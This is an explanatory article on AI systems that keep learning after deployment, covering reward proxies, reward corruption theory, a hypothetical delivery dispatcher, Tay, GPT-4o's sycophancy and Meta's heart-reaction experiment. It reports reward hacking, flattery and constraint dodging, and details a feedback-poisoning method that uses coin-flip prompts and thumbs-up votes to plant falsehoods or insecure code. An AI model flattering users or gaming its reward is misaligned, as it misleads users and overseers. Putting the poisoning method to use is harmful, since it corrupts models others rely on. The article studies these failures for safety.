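# Exploited reward constraints and side effects in AI systems that keep learning after deployment

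## What is a continuously learning system, and what can go wrong with one?

A continuously learning system is an AI system whose behaviour keeps changing after release because of what happens while people use it. The change may be in the system's weights (the numbers in a neural network that determine how it responds to an input) or in a lasting memory that the system consults later. Such systems have been used in production in a code editor and a ride-hailing service. Most AI products are instead frozen systems, which a developer trains, tests, releases and then leaves alone until a newer version replaces them.

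A system that keeps learning after deployment needs some signal of success, and that signal is nearly always a stand-in for what its designers want. For example, a delivery company wants to serve its customers well, but it can more easily count on-time deliveries. If the system keeps adjusting itself to raise that count after testing has ended, any difference between the count and good service can lead to behaviour that nobody chose.

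### The learning loop

The usual method is reinforcement learning. At each step, the system receives a description of its situation, called the *state*, and picks an *action*. The rule it uses to pick actions is its *policy*, which in practice is usually a trained network. The system then receives a number, the *reward*, that scores the outcome. An *update* changes the policy slightly so that actions that brought high reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats.

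Cursor Tab is a working example. It is a feature of the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025), a post by Cursor employees, describes a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive when p is above 25%. A policy that maximises this reward will therefore show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%, even though no engineer wrote that threshold into it. The production reward is more complicated and also accounts for a suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code.

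Tab's updates follow a formula called the policy gradient. Write θ for the network's weights, π(a|s,θ) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, R(s,a) for the reward and J(θ) for the average reward. Then

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a|s,θ) · R(s,a)].

To apply the formula, Cursor finds the direction in which to move the weights to make each suggestion more likely, multiplies it by the reward that suggestion earned, and averages the results over many suggestions. Moving the weights in the resulting direction tends to make accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The formula holds only for suggestions drawn from the current policy, so after changing the weights, Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new data. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a *checkpoint* (one saved version of the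 weights) and gather the data for the next step.

The *true objective* is what the designers want, which in Cursor's case is a more productive programmer. Acceptance is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the true objective. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the two can diverge in Copilot, a rival product. GitHub first tuned Copilot for the highest acceptance rate it could get, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It added other measures, including how many accepted characters the programmer keeps.

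### Three arrangements

"Continuously learning" covers more than one design, and the differences matter for what can go wrong and how fast.

When a deployed model is frozen, nothing users do changes the model they are using. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from around the turn of 2026, gives the example of a user praising a chatbot's answer, which leaves the weights unchanged. One reason for freezing models is that new training tends to overwrite what a network already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Another is that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every reaction. Use can still shape later versions if the developer trains them on records of earlier ones, but the developer can then inspect the data and test the new model before releasing it.

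The second arrangement uses data from live use to update the model's weights. Systems vary in how continuously they learn. A Tab checkpoint stays fixed until the next release, while Lyft's matching system, described below, revises its estimates every few seconds. Cursor has since extended this training from Tab to Composer, a coding agent that carries out whole tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report new checkpoints as often as every five hours.

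An agent can also keep its weights fixed and store what it learns as text. According to Transformer, the Claude models store information from chats in a separate database and look it up when needed, much as they would read an attached file. The same network may then behave differently from one day to the next because it retrieves different text. Such a system counts as continuously learning here, even without a reward or an update formula. A developer can at least read its memory if the entries are in plain language.

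In late 2026, the large language models that most people know normally have frozen weights, often with a memory attached. Memory has become a selling point. Meta's AI chief said in October that the company's new Muse Wonder model could carry information across "days, weeks, months", according to The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026). Updating the weights of such general models while they are in use is still a research subject. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) observes that existing models cannot learn continually or move what they pick up in a conversation into their long-term weights, and proposes a scheduled offline phase for doing so. Google publicised the method in late October, but Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes it as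 far from a product. The tests used open models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters rather than Google's own Gemini, and the new facts came from documents rather than conversations with users. Nobody outside the team had replicated the results.

A November preprint went further and had an open model with 27 billion weights edit some of its own weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication of this work either. The systems that learn from live use today have narrower jobs and quick, plentiful feedback, such as a keypress or a completed trip.

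### The case for learning after deployment

In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make the fullest case that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual. They call the prevailing practice of freezing a policy after training "train-then-fix". It produced the field's most famous results, including AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol and controllers for stratospheric balloons. In their view, it worked because the settings did not change, were easy to simulate, or involved deployments too short or too confined for conditions to drift far from the training data. A policy that stays in service for longer decays until its owners notice and retrain it, then decays again, so its performance follows a sawtooth pattern. In their small simulation, a fixed policy for a pendulum failed as rust stiffened the joint, while a policy that kept learning kept working.

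The general term for this drift is *non-stationarity*, which means change over time in the environment, the users or the goal. Behdin and colleagues trace it to four sources.

- The system's own actions change its surroundings. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content alters what its users like.
- The environment changes for reasons outside the system's control, such as the seasons, market shifts, new regulations or worn hardware.
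- Goals change. The people in charge revise their priorities or add a safety requirement, and what counted as good behaviour last year no longer does.
- Situations turn up that no finite training phase contained. The authors regard this as unavoidable, since the world is far more complex than any model of it, and they single out rare disasters that a system may treat as impossible.

The argument for continued learning applies to "measurable deployment", where the best policy is out of practical reach but a reward still arrives after release. Freezing such a system discards information. The argument does not extend to checkers, which computer scientists have solved completely, because a program that already plays perfectly has nothing to gain from more learning. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* makes a similar complaint about language models, that a laboratory uses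 perhaps 30 to 50% of its computing power to serve users, yet almost none of what happens there improves the model. The essay also gives the opposing view that a model able to hold months of experience in its working context might not need to change its weights at all.

Behdin and colleagues offer two production systems as proof, Cursor Tab and Lyft. They see novelty as the main pressure at Cursor, because the model constantly encounters code unlike anything in its training set. Cursor reports that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers gave both models the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement is therefore mostly fewer unwanted interruptions, which is worth having. But Cursor trained the model to raise acceptance, and these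 figures don't show whether anyone wrote better code.

At Lyft the main pressure comes from the system's own actions, because every match moves a driver to another part of the city. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe the algorithm that the company rolled out in 2021. A driver's state is a place and time together with local supply and demand, the action is to take a trip or wait, and the reward is the fare, or zero for waiting. From this the system estimates V(s), the amount that a driver in state s can expect to earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to make $300 and another makes $150, the estimate for Oakland at 7 am is $225. After a trip the system corrects the estimate:

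V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γ^d · V(s′) − V(s)).

Here r is the fare, s′ the destination, d the length of the trip, γ the discount on later earnings, and α the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for Oakland is $225, and a driver leaves there on a $45 trip to a spot in San Francisco where the estimate is $200. Ignoring the discount, the trip went 45 + 200 − 225 = $20 better than expected, so with α at 0.1 the Oakland estimate rises by $2. Idle drivers lower it slightly every four seconds. The system then chooses the set of matches with the highest total value. When Miami ran short of drivers around New Year's Eve, the estimates rose above the previous week's and came back down within days. Earlier systems of this type learned offline from old records and might keep the same estimates for a week.

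Lyft could not test the new algorithm by giving it to half its users, because both halves would have drawn on the same drivers, so it switched the algorithm on and off for whole regions. With the algorithm on, the number of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13% and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimated from internal models that the extra revenue was over $30 million a year. However, the trial compared the new system with an older one that neither looked ahead to where a trip would leave the driver nor learned live. The trial shows that the combination of these two changes worked, but not how much of the $30 million came from live learning, which is the part that matters to Behdin and colleagues.

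Their argument also explicitly assumes that a trustworthy reward exists. They list click-through rates, revenue and suggestion acceptance as examples of reliable feedback. Those signals arrive dependably, but GitHub's experience with acceptance rates suggests that a dependable signal can still favor the wrong behavior. A system that keeps learning from a poor proxy can develop new faults throughout its use, while a frozen one keeps the faults it had at release. It is disputed whether this makes freezing safer. Behdin and colleagues think it doesn't, because a fixed policy can also become dangerous as the world changes.

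### The dispatcher

A food-delivery company might use a learning system to dispatch its couriers. The state is the list of open orders and the couriers' locations. For each order, the system can assign a courier, hold the order for a while, or cancel it. It earns +1 for an on-time delivery and −1 for a late one. Cancelled orders don't count, because customers sometimes change their minds and the engineers saw no reason to penalize the system for that. Every night, the company updates the policy using the day's results. The true objective is for customers to get their food promptly, without harm to anyone else, and the on-time score is the proxy.

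Suppose the clock that records deliveries in one district starts to run ten minutes slow. An order that arrives eight minutes late is then logged as on time, and the dispatcher receives +1 when it should have received −1. This is *reward corruption*, a difference between the reward a system receives and the reward it should have received. Here the corruption comes from a faulty measurement, since the scoring rule itself is sound. If the dispatcher were frozen, the fault would only distort the company's statistics. A dispatcher that keeps learning, however, learns from the false scores that delays in that district carry no penalty, and within some weeks it is sending couriers there last.

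Even if every clock is correct, the dispatcher can earn more reward by serving people badly. If an order has a chance p of arriving on time, attempting it brings an expected reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Cancelling it brings 0, so cancelling earns more whenever p is below one half. Cursor used the same arithmetic, with a reward of zero for silence, to teach its model when to stay quiet, but the delivery company does not want its dispatcher to learn to cancel difficult orders. Suppose a day has 100 orders, 80 with a 90% chance of being on time and 20 with a 30% chance. A dispatcher that attempts them all can expect 78 on-time deliveries and a score of 56. One that cancels the 20 difficult orders can expect 72 on-time deliveries and a score of 64. Its on-time rate among completed orders also rises from 78% to 90%, so the manager's dashboard shows an improvement even though 20 people did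 not get their dinner.

A *constraint* is any part of the training set-up meant to forbid or limit behaviour, such as a penalty, a budget, an exclusion rule or a hard limit. The −1 for lateness is a constraint. When the dispatcher cancels orders that are likely to be late, it avoids the penalty as written but defeats its purpose, which is called *constraint exploitation*. This is one form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward in any way that does not serve the true objective. If the dispatcher also set the promised delivery times, it could quote everyone two hours and collect +1 even when the food arrived cold. That would also be reward hacking, but the dispatcher would not be escaping a constraint. In both cases the system computes the reward exactly as its designers wrote it, so checking the measuring equipment would not reveal the problem.

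Suppose the company closes the loophole by giving a cancellation the same −1 as a late delivery. The dispatcher then learns to raise its score by giving each courier one more order per trip, on a schedule that a careful cyclist could not keep. Couriers start to speed and run red lights. The food arrives on time, the log is accurate, and the customers may be pleased. The danger on the road is a *side effect*, a change that the system causes in something its reward does not measure. Measuring punctuality more carefully would not reveal the danger, because the data does not include the figure the company would need, perhaps accidents per kilometre.

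The fourth problem takes longer to develop. Customers on the edge of town get the most late deliveries, and in the months before the company fixed its scoring they also got the most cancellations. Some of them stop ordering. Their difficult orders disappear from the log, so the average score rises and the nightly update has fewer orders from the outskirts to learn from. Service there gets worse, and more people leave. This is a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data or the people that later train it. A frozen dispatcher could drive the same customers away, but it would not retrain every night on the records of those who stayed. Closing the cancellation loophole would not bring the lost customers back. The company would have to compare each district's orders per household with figures from before the dispatcher started work to find out that they had gone.

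## How does a reward signal that worked in testing become corrupted in production?

Developers usually check a reward before release under controlled conditions. The dispatcher's engineers might first train it in a simulated city, where couriers start every day at their depots, the simulator records the exact minute each order arrives, and customers neither lie nor leave. There, the −1 for lateness applies only to late deliveries. A real city has faulty clocks and customers who press buttons for their own reasons, so the same scoring rule can produce different scores.

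### What a laboratory set-up assumes

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine difficulties that arise in working systems, such as recommenders, robots and data-centre cooling, but are left out of research set-ups. Several affect the reward. The table applies these to the dispatcher, along with one about who gives the feedback.

| In the laboratory | In use | Effect on the dispatcher's reward |
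|---|---|---|
| Each trial ends and the environment resets | The system runs once and its mistakes persist | Customers lost in March place no orders in April, so April's score partly reflects March's decisions |
| Sensors are accurate | Sensors drift, stick or drop out | A slow clock turns late deliveries into on-time ones |
| The reward arrives at once | It may arrive weeks later | Refund claims come in after the nightly update that needed them |
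| A simulated or paid user follows fixed instructions | Strangers give feedback, or don't, for reasons nobody can observe | A low rating may refer to the food |
| The designers know what to optimise | Owners find out what they want as they go | Nobody thought of penalising cancellations |

Mistakes do no lasting harm in a simulation that resets after each attempt. The follow-up tests in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gave each learning program 30,000 attempts at a task such as making a simulated body walk, and however badly the body fell, the next attempt began afresh. A deployed system has nowhere separate to practise and learns from the people it serves, so its developers have to limit how much it experiments. Its records then cover a narrow range of situations.

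The developers also lose an independent test. In a simulator, they can train a policy on a faulty reward and then evaluate the policy with a correct one. In production, they often use the same signal for training and evaluation, so a fault can raise both the training reward and the reported performance.

The 2020 tests give some idea of how much each departure from laboratory conditions reduces performance. The researchers ran two leading algorithms on four simulated bodies, from a cart balancing a pole to a humanoid, and introduced one fault at a time. Sensors that stuck at an old value or dropped out lowered the final performance significantly. Changing a body's dimensions or joints after training sometimes made the policy fail completely. Late rewards did less damage than late observations or late actions. On the simpler bodies, performance didn't fall much until rewards were about 100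 time steps late, but the humanoid's performance fell sooner.

That last result is only partly encouraging. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues delayed the reward but did not falsify it, so their programs could still work out which action had earned it. In a recommender, the reaction that matters may take weeks to arrive, which is too long for a system that updates every few hours. Its developers will be tempted to use a quicker signal, such as a click. A click is also harder to interpret than a simulator's score, because nobody can observe whether a user who ignored a film disliked it or never noticed it.

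Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that product owners often don't know clearly what they want to optimise. Once a system has learned to raise one metric, the owners discover others they wanted to protect. Goals, users and surroundings also drift, as Behdin and colleagues describe.

### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the problem in mathematical form. They take the usual model of reinforcement learning and give each state s two rewards, both between 0 and 1. The *true reward*, Ṙ(s), is what the designers would want the system to receive there. The *observed reward*, R̂(s), is what it does receive. A *corruption function* C connects the two:

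R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

Where the reward signal is sound, the corruption function C_s returns the true reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that C_s returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. The robot receives only the observed reward, R̂, so a conventional learning algorithm will make it return to the shower as often as possible.

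Corruption differs from ordinary noise. If a sensor errs upwards as often as downwards, the errors cancel out over many observations, and most learning algorithms can handle them. In the shower, the sensor errs in the same direction every time, so collecting more data there only makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

The definition also covers a boat-racing game in which the program circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. The game counted the points correctly, but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to count. This section instead deals with signals corrupted at the source, by a faulty instrument or by the people who supply the feedback.

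No learning algorithm can guarantee good performance if it knows nothing about how its reward might be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy chosen with knowledge of the true reward function. Their "no free lunch" theorem states that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

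The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward of every state is 1 − Ṙ(s), so good states are bad and bad ones good. The corruption function changes to match: C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror world is then

C⁻_s(1 − Ṙ(s)) = C_s(Ṙ(s)) = R̂(s),

which is exactly what the system observes in the original. Since it cannot tell the two apart, it behaves the same way in both.

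Suppose the system collects a true reward of G over t steps in the original world and t − G in the mirror world. If M is the most and m the least that any policy could collect in the original world, then the most any policy could collect in the mirror world is t − m. The system's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, which is the regret of the worst possible policy, so the system's regret in at least one of the worlds is at least half that of the worst policy. With t = 100, M = 90 and m = 10, a policy that is perfect in the original world has a regret of 80 in the mirror world. A policy that hedges and collects 50 has a regret of 40 in both.

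The result shows that some assumption about the corruption is unavoidable. Everitt and colleagues call it unsurprising, and no engineer believes that every reward might be inverted. A second theorem shows that one obvious assumption is too weak. Suppose only a few states are corrupt, many states offer a good reward, and the system can move freely between states. Even if the system treats the observed reward as evidence about the true one instead of simply maximizing it, in some cases it loses nearly all the true reward it could have earned. After exploring, it settles in whichever state its evidence favours. If that state is corrupt, nothing the system has observed elsewhere contradicts the false reward, because it can observe a state's reward only while in that state.

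The solution is to let the system learn about a state from somewhere else, which Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback. For example, a supervisor at the laboratory could evaluate a description of the robot standing in the shower. If at most q of the places from which the system gets its reward information are corrupt, it can learn the true reward of every state, provided it can check each one either from a place known to be sound or from more than 2q places. In the second case, the system can rely on a majority vote, because at most q of any 2q + 1 reports are false and the remaining reports, at least q + 1 of them, all agree on the true reward.

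This depends on the number of faults being limited and someone knowing the limit. It suits sensor failures, where a short circuit in one room does not affect readings in another. Everitt and colleagues think human errors, such as a supervisor's misjudgements, probably need different assumptions. If all the sources are consistently wrong in the same way, the impossibility result applies again.

### The dispatcher's slow clock

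The slow clock fits this model. Suppose a courier collects two orders at once, one for Northside, where the clock is accurate, and one for Riverside, where it runs ten minutes slow. Whichever order the courier delivers second will arrive eight minutes late. The true reward is +1 for the first delivery and −1 for the second, so the total is 0 whichever district comes first, and the true reward gives no reason to prefer either.

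The observed reward depends on which area the dispatcher serves first. Going to Northside first earns +1 for Northside and, because the Riverside clock hides the delay, +1 for Riverside as well, for a total of 2. Going to Riverside first earns +1 for Riverside and −1 for Northside, for a total of 0. With 50 such pairs a day, the dispatcher can earn 100 points by always serving Riverside last, although the true score is 0. Fifty Riverside customers then wait too long every day, while the company's records list every order as on time.

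The Riverside clock always errs in the same direction, so each nightly update strengthens the preference for going to Northside first. If the clocks in both districts were sometimes ten minutes fast and sometimes ten minutes slow, the errors would slow learning without favouring either district. No one could detect the mistake from the log alone, because it would contain the same entries if the clock were right and Riverside's orders really did arrive on time. In that case, going to Northside first would be the correct policy.

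Now suppose the courier's phone also records the delivery time. If the phone and the clock show different times, the company knows that something is wrong, but not which record is correct. If it can assume that at most one source is faulty, it can find the faulty one by adding a third, the time at which the customer confirms receipt. For the late Riverside order, the phone and the customer's confirmation both show that the delivery was late, so the company rejects the clock's time. The reward drops to −1, and the advantage of serving Northside first disappears. A supervisor with a reliable watch could establish the correct time without this comparison for any delivery she attends.

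The three sources have to fail independently. If the phone and the customer's app both get the time from the same company server as the Riverside clock, and that server is slow, all three will agree on the wrong time. Independence comes up again below, where the readings come from people.

### Hostile users: Tay

Users can deliberately supply false signals, and Microsoft is a well-known example of a company that failed to prepare for them. Its research division and Bing search team launched the chatbot Tay on Wednesday 23 March 2016, and by Friday the company was apologising for Tay's offensive tweets, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. According to Wikipedia's article *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets.

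Microsoft tested its chatbot Tay before releasing it. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study, quotes the apology by Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research at the time. His team had built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions. The team released Tay on Twitter because it expected the system to improve through contact with more people, but Lee wrote that some users mounted a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

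Much less is known about how Tay learned. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that Tay's website claimed it got smarter the more people chatted with it. But PCWorld noted that Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had typed "repeat after me" with a phrase, which Tay repeated and added to its vocabulary, but this was not established. Repeating a phrase requires no learning. Without an explanation from Microsoft, outsiders cannot tell whether the hostile messages changed Tay's weights, entered a memory, or were only repeated, or whether a reward was involved.

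Tay is therefore weak evidence about reward corruption, although people often cite it as a lesson in what happens when a system learns from the public. It is better evidence about testing, because Microsoft studied the bot with different kinds of users but did not prepare it for a group working together to break it.

### Poisoned feedback buttons

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer, and some developers train later versions on these ratings. This seems safe if users can only rate what the model has written and if one person's votes have little effect among everyone else's. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions.

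Their attacker has an ordinary account and wants the model to treat an imaginary animal called a wag as real. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin. On heads it should reply that the wag is an African jungle animal that likes apples, and on tails that the wag is not a recognised species. The attacker gives the false answer a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. The coin flip gets around the first safeguard because the model writes the falsehood itself. It also makes the model give each answer some of the time, so the attacker has false answers to reward and training has room to make them more common. When asked to flip the coin, the open model Qwen 2.5 gave the false answer about 47% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 43%. The researchers prompted GPT-5 but did not train it.

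They then trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary ratings. The training method, KTO, makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely, while limiting how far the model drifts from its original version. Before training, Zephyr chose the false description of a wag in 5% of multiple-choice tests. Afterwards it did so in 51%, and in 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. The tests didn't include the coin flip, so the effect had carried over to ordinary questions. Zephyr's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

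Ordinary ratings did little to dilute the attack. In a version with fake financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before any poisoning and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this happens because the attacker's ratings all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and do not counteract them. If they are right, the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share, and being large protects a service less than one might expect.

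But people rarely ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, and the attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. For wags and fake news, it had no effect with training sets of up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% of them were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, false answers appeared 16% of the time. The attack was more effective for insecure code. After training with 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote programs that skip the check on a website's security certificate in 60% of its solutions. The researchers suggest that the model already knew how to write code this way and only had to learn to prefer it, whereas the wag was new.

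The training method also mattered. With DPO, a common alternative that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the researchers report an effect of 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in free answers. They call this comparable to KTO, which overstates the similarity. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between what a model learns to prefer under DPO and what it writes. The attacker wrote 10% of the training pairs outright. Two models preferred the poisoned answer in nearly all of those pairs but produced the attacker's message in only 30% and 7% of answers to new prompts.

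The Hillel experiment used simulated feedback logs and did not attack a real product. A commercial developer may filter its data in ways that the researchers could not test. The results are convincing evidence that a few hundred votes can push a small model towards a bad behaviour it already shows, but much weaker evidence that one user could teach a commercial chatbot a new falsehood.

### Bias from sincere users

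Feedback can mislead even if every user is honest. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a foolish business plan, gets an enthusiastic answer, and gives it a thumbs-up. The rating is sincere and recorded correctly, but the designers would have wanted a low reward for that answer, so the observed reward is higher than the true one. Because people like agreement, this bias can arise even if the system has not learned to manipulate the people who rate it.

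OpenAI ran into this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. An update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

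OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with other changes that included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

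Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the users' votes score the candid answer at 0.4 and the flattering one at 0.9. If the votes make up a share w of the total reward, the candid answer leads by

0.3(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.3 − 0.8w.

With w at 0.2, the lead is 0.14, and training still favours the candid answer. If the developer adds a second signal with the same bias, also with a share of 0.2, the lead becomes −0.02, and training favours flattery. A developer who tested each signal separately would have approved both. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, and it described its diagnosis as an early assessment, so how much the votes contributed remains uncertain.

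The update also generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test, to compare their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI launched the update based on the evaluations and the A/B test results.

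The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, which drew on the same kind of reaction as the new reward. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, OpenAI was checking the Riverside clock against another clock on the same server. The expert testers were closer to an independent source, and OpenAI later wrote that it should have listened to them more closely.

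By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear to OpenAI. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even if the A/B test results are good.

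Meta's experiment with a similar signal allows firmer conclusions about cause because its researchers varied the signal's weight and kept the rest of the training the same. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, a network that predicts a score, to estimate the chance that a reply would receive one. Only about 0.1% of replies do, but the researchers raised the share to 10% in the million examples they used from live conversations.

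The developers had reasons to trust the signal. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, although enjoying the product may well explain both. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score also correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But none of those versions had been trained directly on the hearts, so the correlation showed only that the score was a good forecast for models not trained to raise it.

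Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight for predicted hearts. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
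|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain was from 1,000 hearts per million replies to about 1,280. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% range from just under 1% to almost 19%. The true range is probably wider, because the calculation treats each prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many of them. The version that gained 28% in hearts lost 16% on helpfulness, and both trained versions did somewhat worse on safety, although Han and colleagues describe the method as raising hearts by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety.

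The farewells are a case of reward hacking. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. These hearts were thanks for the whole conversation, but the reward model attributed them to the goodbye, so the trained versions learned to say goodbye without first having a good conversation. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end conversations. In some chats, the aggressive version answered a series of unclear messages with repeated goodbyes.

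The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has turned them down, and it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Filtering the training data reduced the first problem only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counter it. They considered the moderate version a healthy balance and found no repeated goodbyes in it, although the share of its replies containing "bye" had nearly tripled.

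The GPT-4o update and Meta's experiment were both batch updates. Each company collected live user feedback, trained a new version separately and then released it, so the deployed model did not change between releases. OpenAI therefore had an earlier version to restore, and Meta had a baseline to compare against. OpenAI still needed about two days of monitoring to recognise the fault. Cursor Tab's pace is one checkpoint every 1.5 to 2 hours, so a reward fault that went unnoticed for two days could affect 24 to 32 successive versions.

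## How do learning systems exploit the constraints in their reward?

Even when the reward signal is uncorrupted, with every clock right and every rating sincere, a learning system can raise its reward by getting around the rules that its designers wrote into the reward. These rules usually take one of four forms. A *penalty* subtracts from the reward for each violation. A *budget* allows violations up to a set average. A *limit on a measured quantity* caps a measurement such as the length of an answer. An *exclusion rule* leaves certain outcomes out of training.

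A system can exploit a rule without understanding it. Once a policy gets around a constraint by chance, training reinforces that behavior like any other that earns reward.

### Penalties

With a penalty, the system maximises

R − w·C,

where R is the reward for the task, C is the number of violations and w is the weight on each. The penalty works as a price. If an action gains the system g in task reward and causes k violations on average, it pays whenever g is greater than w·k. Missed violations lower the price. If a company notices only one violation in ten, a penalty of 5 costs the system 0.5 on average, and any violation that gains more than 0.5 is still worth committing.

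The boat-racing program that circled a lagoon for points made this kind of trade. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the boat scored on average 20% higher than human players, even though it kept crashing into other boats, catching fire and going the wrong way. The points it earned from hitting targets outweighed whatever time it lost in collisions.

As calculated earlier, attempting an order with a chance p of arriving on time is worth 2p − 1, so the dispatcher cancels when p is below 0.5. Suppose the company introduces a penalty c for each cancellation. The dispatcher now attempts an order when 2p − 1 is greater than −c, which means when

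p > (1 − c)/2.

| Cancellation penalty c | Cancels when p is below | Order with a 30% chance | Order with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Cancels | Cancels |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | Cancels | Cancels |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Attempts | Cancels |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | Attempts | Attempts |
| 1 | 0 | Attempts | Attempts |

The difficult orders in the earlier example had a 30% chance of arriving on time, so a penalty of 0.5 would be enough to end those cancellations. If snow lowers the chance to 10%, the cancellations return even though the reward is unchanged. A penalty of 1 would prevent them in any weather, but the dispatcher would then attempt even hopeless orders, and a customer who could have cooked would wait two hours for a cold meal. If customers prefer a prompt cancellation whenever the chance is below 20%, the right penalty is 0.6. The company has to learn that threshold from its customers,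 because the delivery log doesn't contain it. It also has to decide what counts as a cancellation, because if the penalty covers only the dispatcher's own cancellations, the dispatcher can avoid it by holding an order until the customer cancels.

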